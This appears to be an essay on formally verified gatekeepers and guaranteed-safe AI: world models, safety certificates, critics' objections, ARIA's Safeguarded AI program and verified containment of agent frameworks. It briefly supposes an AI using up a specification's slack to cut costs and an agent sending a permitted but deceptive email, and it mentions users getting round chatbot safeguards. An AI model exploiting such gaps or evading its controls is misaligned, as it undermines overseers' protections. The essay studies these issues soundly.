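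If the radar at Thule had used a neural network, engineers might have proved that small changes to any echo they had on record would not change the network's answer. The moon's echoes would probably have differed from all of these by more than the proofs covered, so the network would still have given an answer, but no proof would have applied to it.

### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Smith returned to machine intelligence in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which distinguishes reckoning from judgment. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he described reckoning as the "calculative rationality" at which computers excel, and he included deep learning in it. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

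Brian Cantwell Smith thought neural networks improved on earlier AI programs, which depended on programmers to divide the world into neat objects and properties in advance. That dependence was much of what he had complained about in 1985. A trained network can pick up detail that nobody has a word for. But he thought it still lacked the judgment that the officers at Thule had. Someone with judgment knows that there is a real object out there, that "missile" may be the wrong description of it, and that being wrong matters. Robustness guarantees only that an answer stays the same under small changes, so it can't replace judgment, which includes recognizing when the answer has to change.

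The political theorist Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's conception of judgment is highly idealized. She argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but that its implications for when and how to use AI are less clear than he suggests. The collision-avoidance networks illustrate her point, because they have no commitments, yet if they give good advice faster than a pilot could, an airline would be foolish to wait for a machine with judgment. People often fall short of Smith's standard too, especially when they have only a few minutes to decide. Smith could reply that avoiding a collision is a narrow task that people have already described well, and that he was worried about machines working outside such tasks.

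Judgment in Smith's sense combines noticing that a description doesn't fit the world with caring whether it does. The officers at Thule were useful because they noticed that a description didn't fit, and a machine might do that without caring about anything. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem showed a modest form of noticing when they caught each other's false statements, though they were working in mathematics and had a proof checker. To prove that a system will notice when its description of the world has failed, somebody would first have to specify what counts as failure, including kinds nobody has thought of.

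## Proposals for AI with guaranteed safety, and the objection about the world model

Engineers can seek guarantees about an AI system without proving anything about its neural network. They can treat the network's outputs as suggestions and have a simpler program, called a gatekeeper, block any suggestion that lacks a proof of safety.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named a family of such proposals. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. They argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

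### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guarantee of this kind starts from a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. A verifier then shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

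The proposals include a world model because people usually care about outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. McCarthy had drawn the same distinction between outputs and outcomes for his control tower.

Each part can be more or less rigorous, and the paper ranks the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

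| Part | Bottom of the scale | Partway up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalize | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
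| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: an automatic search for inputs that make the system fail | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8 the verifier can calculate what share of possible cases it has not yet covered, and at level 9 it gives an upper limit on the chance of failure. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

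The paper allows for uncertainty in two ways. A world model can assign probabilities to what might happen, or weight several rival models. It can also be nondeterministic, listing possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human beings, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and easy to understand. A self-driving car's model would include everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predict what she will do, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in every case. It is hard to decide what to include. If the model allows pedestrians to leap in front of the car at any moment, the verifier can prove the car safe only if it stays parked.

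### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued more boldly that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI, because no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which software comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips would run only software with such a proof. Secure hardware would also enforce what they call provable contracts by checking that an action complies with a formal rule before a device carries it out. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each work only if given a proof of safety.

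Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs finally deployed to be ordinary code with proofs attached, rather than neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful algorithms and then write them out in this form. People would still write the specifications, with AI's help.

The most debatable claim in the paper is that the behavior of physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Both men also co-wrote the 2024 paper, which is more cautious about modeling people.

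### The proposals on Smith's diagram

The new proposals fit on Smith's diagram of computer, model and world without much trouble:

```
AI SYSTEM  <--- verifier --->  WORLD MODEL  <------>  WORLD
```

The verifier checks the system against the world model but does not check the model against the world. Its certificate therefore shows what Smith called relative consistency. Dalrymple and colleagues are open about this, since their definition requires only that the system satisfy the specification "with respect to the world model".

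These proposals introduce a model that is a separate object, which people have to write down or generate and which can include its own uncertainty. In Smith's examples, the model was mostly in the designers' heads, or scattered through the program and the specification. Regulators and outside experts can read an explicit model and object to it. The proposals would also make people try to write down their assumptions, which Smith complained they usually could not do.

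But the definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification. This is the kind of completeness claim that failed in the invented warning program. The verifier can't check it, because anything missing from the world model is also missing from the proof. People may have good reason to believe that a system meets the definition, but that reason has to come from something other than the certificate.

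### A certificate for a water tank

A small example shows how much such a certificate can achieve. Suppose an AI system controls the pumps for a waterworks tank. Let `x` be the water level in centimeters above its target, negative if below. Every hour the AI chooses `u`, the change in level that the pumps will produce. Rain, leaks and customers change the level by a further amount `w`, which engineers call a disturbance.

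- **World model:** the next level is `x′ = x + u + w`, and `w` is always between −5 and 5.
- **Specification:** at the end of every hour, `x` is between −10 and 10. Above that the tank overflows, and below it the pumps run dry.
- **Gatekeeper:** if `x + u` is between −5 and 5, use the AI's choice. Otherwise ignore the AI and use `u = −x/2`, which moves the level halfway back to the target.

The proof uses an invariant, like the one for the multiplication program. Suppose `x` is between −10 and 10 when an hour begins. If the gatekeeper accepts the AI's choice, `x + u` is within 5 of the target. If it uses the backup rule, `x + u` equals `x/2`, which is also within 5. The disturbance then moves the level by at most 5 more, so `x′` is between −10 and 10. A tank that starts within its limits therefore stays within them as long as the world model is true.

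The proof assumes nothing about the AI, which could be a network with a trillion parameters or could be picking numbers at random. The rain is treated as a nondeterministic disturbance, so the proof requires only a worst-case bound on it, not a forecast.

Now suppose a water main bursts and `w` is −6. If the AI had let `x + u` fall to −5, the level drops to −11 and the pumps run dry within the hour. The AI might well have done that to save on pumping, since the gatekeeper allowed it. Starting from the target, the backup rule alone would have kept the level within its limits for two hours of the same leak, at −6 and then −9, before it reached −10.5 in the third. An AI that is good at cutting costs will tend to use up any slack the specification leaves, and that slack also protected against mistakes in the model.

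A faulty sensor would do more damage. If its reading sticks at 0, the AI can lower the tank by 5 centimeters an hour, and the gatekeeper will approve every step. The specification could also be too weak. It doesn't cover water quality, so the AI could leave the same water standing in the tank for a month.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to put a number on doubts about the model. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most `ε` in each step, a policy proved safe for `n` steps should actually stay safe with probability at least

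`(1 − ε)^n`

Strictly, `ε` must limit the chance of an error in the next step, given that the model has been right so far. A year has 8,760 hours. If the chance of a disturbance above 5 centimeters is one in 10,000 each hour, the formula guarantees only a 42 percent chance of a safe year. If it is one in a million, the formula guarantees 99.1 percent. The proof is the same in both cases, and the guarantees differ only because of the hourly chance, which people have to estimate from what they know about rain and pipes.

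### Missing rules and missing data

The tank is an easy case, because a waterworks has years of records showing how fast the water level can change. Andrew Dickson, one of the proposals' most detailed critics, argues that the threats people worry about most are nothing like the tank. Formal proofs need complete rules, and nobody has such rules for biology or society.

Dickson's main example is the DNA synthesis machine. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its harm. Even with perfect rules, a simulation would need data on the body's initial state. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would need a million times as much. Society may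 be even harder to simulate, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads anyone depends on who repeats it, to whom and in what context.

He also points out that engineers who already use formal verification make much weaker claims about it. A verification tool helped show that the landing software for the Perseverance Mars rover was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

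In a published reply to critics, Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, argues that a world model must be sound but need not be precise. For example, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody knows the exact temperature. Scientists could rule out viruses that infect people without simulating a human body. They could compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any virus that might be able to get in. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

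This is a good answer to the demand for complete simulation. The tank's certificate works the same way, with a limit on the weather instead of a forecast. But a limit can also be wrong. Somebody has to know that the list of surface proteins is complete and that a virus has no other way into a cell. "Cannot enter a human cell" is also narrower than "harmless", since a virus that destroyed the wheat crop would pass.

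Steve Omohundro gives a narrower answer that is easier to defend. He proposes that a biosafety board approve a list of DNA sequences and that the synthesis machine provably make nothing else. He says he never meant for machines to work out which DNA is safe. The proof involves no biology and guarantees only that the machine makes what the board has approved, so the board's judgment is no more reliable than before.

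Dickson raises another problem that the replies don't solve. A buyer who receives a valid proof about a synthesis machine still has to check that the machine on her bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. If she is using a chatbot on a distant server, she can't inspect the machine at all. The proposals include hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, which would help, but somebody has to inspect that hardware too.

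### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that anyone who offers a world model, a specification and a verifier hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they still have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He thinks proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

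Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They write that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model simply makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model good enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

Relying on a world model does move the problem, but it can also make the problem much easier. For the tank, "Is this AI safe?" became "Can the level change by more than 5 centimeters in an hour?", which the waterworks can look up. For a chatbot that must never mislead anyone, the new question is what every possible reader will do with every possible answer, which is no easier than the old one. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong where nobody understands the surroundings better than the AI, and weak elsewhere. The reply that every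 method has assumptions is true, but most other methods don't promise a guarantee.

A second reply in the 2024 paper is less convincing. The paper argues that AI systems are most dangerous if they can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that accurate world models must be possible if AI can become that capable. But an attacker and a defender need different models. A burglar needs to know about only one unlocked window and can change his plan on the way, whereas the owner has to know about every window. Even if an AI's own model were accurate, people might not be able to read and audit it.

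Supporters also mention cryptography and aircraft control, which show that a model can be far from complete and still give useful guarantees. But the Wi-Fi handshake also had a cryptographic proof, and that did not prevent the attack. Aircraft controllers have a better record partly because engineers design the airplane as well as the model, and can test the model against the airplane in flight. Smith would have called these systematic domains. Ammann largely agrees about the approach's scope. She considers it well suited to electrical grids and supply chains but not to chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally.

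The remaining defense is to expect the model to fail sometimes. Dalrymple and colleagues want the running system to watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if it finds any, to hand control to a trustworthy backup. They add that a certificate could be valid for only a limited time, after which the system must be verified again or stop. In one such design, the verifier only has to prove that for the next couple of steps the backup could still recover, not that the AI's plan is safe indefinitely. In the tank, engineers could hand over to the backup whenever the disturbance exceeds 4 centimeters, which would trigger the change in time for a storm that builds up slowly but not for a burst main.

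Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but has said it would be pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That seems unfair to the design, because the guarantee depends on a condition and the monitor checks whether that condition holds. But it is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", which the public would misunderstand much as Smith feared a general would misunderstand "correct".

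### Two arguments from logic

Omohundro has defended the program on more general grounds, arguing that by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that actually holds for a system has a formal proof, so people who want safe systems may as well find the proofs. But the theorem guarantees a proof from given axioms only if the statement is true in *every* structure that satisfies them. A real tank might stay within its limits for thirty years because the storms happened to be mild. If the axioms allow a disturbance of 6 centimeters, they can't be used to prove that the tank will stay within those limits. The theorem concerns the left side of Smith's diagram, and it can't show that the axioms describe the tank.

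*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a logical argument against the proposals. It considers a guardrail that decides which programs an AI agent may run. If "dangerous" describes what a program does, and some programs are dangerous while others are not, the paper proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow all the others. It also proves that any finite blacklist misses some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many of them.

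Both results are compatible with a useful gatekeeper, because a gatekeeper can be useful even if it blocks some harmless actions. The tank's gatekeeper does this whenever it rejects a choice that would have been fine in calm weather. The result about blacklists also doesn't apply to a finite list of permitted actions, such as the one Omohundro proposes for DNA. But the theorem shows that a perfectly safe gatekeeper for arbitrary programs must sometimes block harmless actions, and users who find this annoying may turn it off.

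Omohundro sees the present dispute as a continuation of the one from 1979. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he cited De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's attack on program verification, blamed it for setting computer science back by decades, and connected it with today's insecure software. His criticism has some basis, since some of their predictions were wrong. But Dickson's objection about modeling the world is much like their objection about specifying real systems.

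### The Safeguarded AI program

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, was the program's first director. The plan was to show advanced AI doing valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

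ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing the mathematics for certificates showing that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Nine more teams received funding in April 2025 to work on quantitative guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

General-purpose AI then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he had stopped a planned strand of work on training specialized AI systems to use the program's tools because he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the abilities needed anyway. The £18 million for that strand went to the tools instead.

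ARIA also canceled a planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment or operations. This cut matters more for the argument about world models. According to the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". Ammann published a revised plan, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026 as the new director. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program will focus first on cybersecurity and end in late 2027.

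Nobody at ARIA has said that the world models failed, and the change does not show that they did. Some of the first-round projects continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and begun working with industrial partners. But the canceled round was to include the program's most ambitious demonstrations of AI controlling physical systems under guarantees, so the central claim has been tested less than its supporters hoped.

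Ammann also accepts two of the critics' points. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit carefully. She lists among the program's open problems how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system in question and not a different one, which was Dickson's worry about the synthesis machine.

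### Verified software around an AI system

Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start because its world model can be small. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for funding proposals, argues that an attack sent through a wire can succeed only by making code behave in a way its designers did not intend. If engineers specify the permitted behavior and prove that the code never departs from it, such attacks cannot succeed. The argument does not cover phishing, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks. Even perfect proofs would therefore prevent at most 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, which is the share that the estimate ARIA uses assigns to attacks that need no trickery or compromised suppliers.

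ARIA also concedes that the specification may be incomplete, that the description of the attacker may omit real attacks, and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail. It therefore planned to use an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week reviewing what went wrong. This is a sensible response to Smith because the attackers test the link that no proof covers. However, a week is short, and the attackers too will try only what they can think of. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, worth £22 million, with targets that include code on Android devices and software for containing AI agents.

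The work of proving programs correct may not be the main obstacle. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* extrapolates from the seL4 kernel and assumes that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. On that basis, verifying 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years even if AI made the work ten times faster. The proofs for 123 software libraries that Anthropic announced in October suggest that this estimate is far too pessimistic. The essay also warns that AI can help people write specifications, but "we need to know what we want", and that warning has held up better.

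*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes the verification of PocketFlow, a small agent framework. An agent framework is software that turns a language model's output into actions such as writing a file or sending a request. Moon and Varshney used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represented the AI as a procedure that may return any action in the framework's list, and proved that whatever it returns, the framework produces only effects that a stated policy allows. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, under restrictions meant to prevent trivially true specifications.

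This approach has the same structure as the tank's certificate and the same strength, which is that nobody has to trust the AI. Its trusted base includes the policy, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. It also includes what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified interface. A flaw in the operating system could make that assumption false, and they mention a recently disclosed one that had been in Linux for nearly a decade. They also recommend running the framework inside an ordinary sandbox.

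The guarantee is possible because it requires almost no world model. It covers which actions leave the framework, not their effects, so in McCarthy's terms it is an illocutionary specification. A policy can stop an agent from deleting a database or sending data to an unapproved address. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from the guarantee's scope, so the proof still holds if a permitted email to the accounts department contains a lie that someone there believes.
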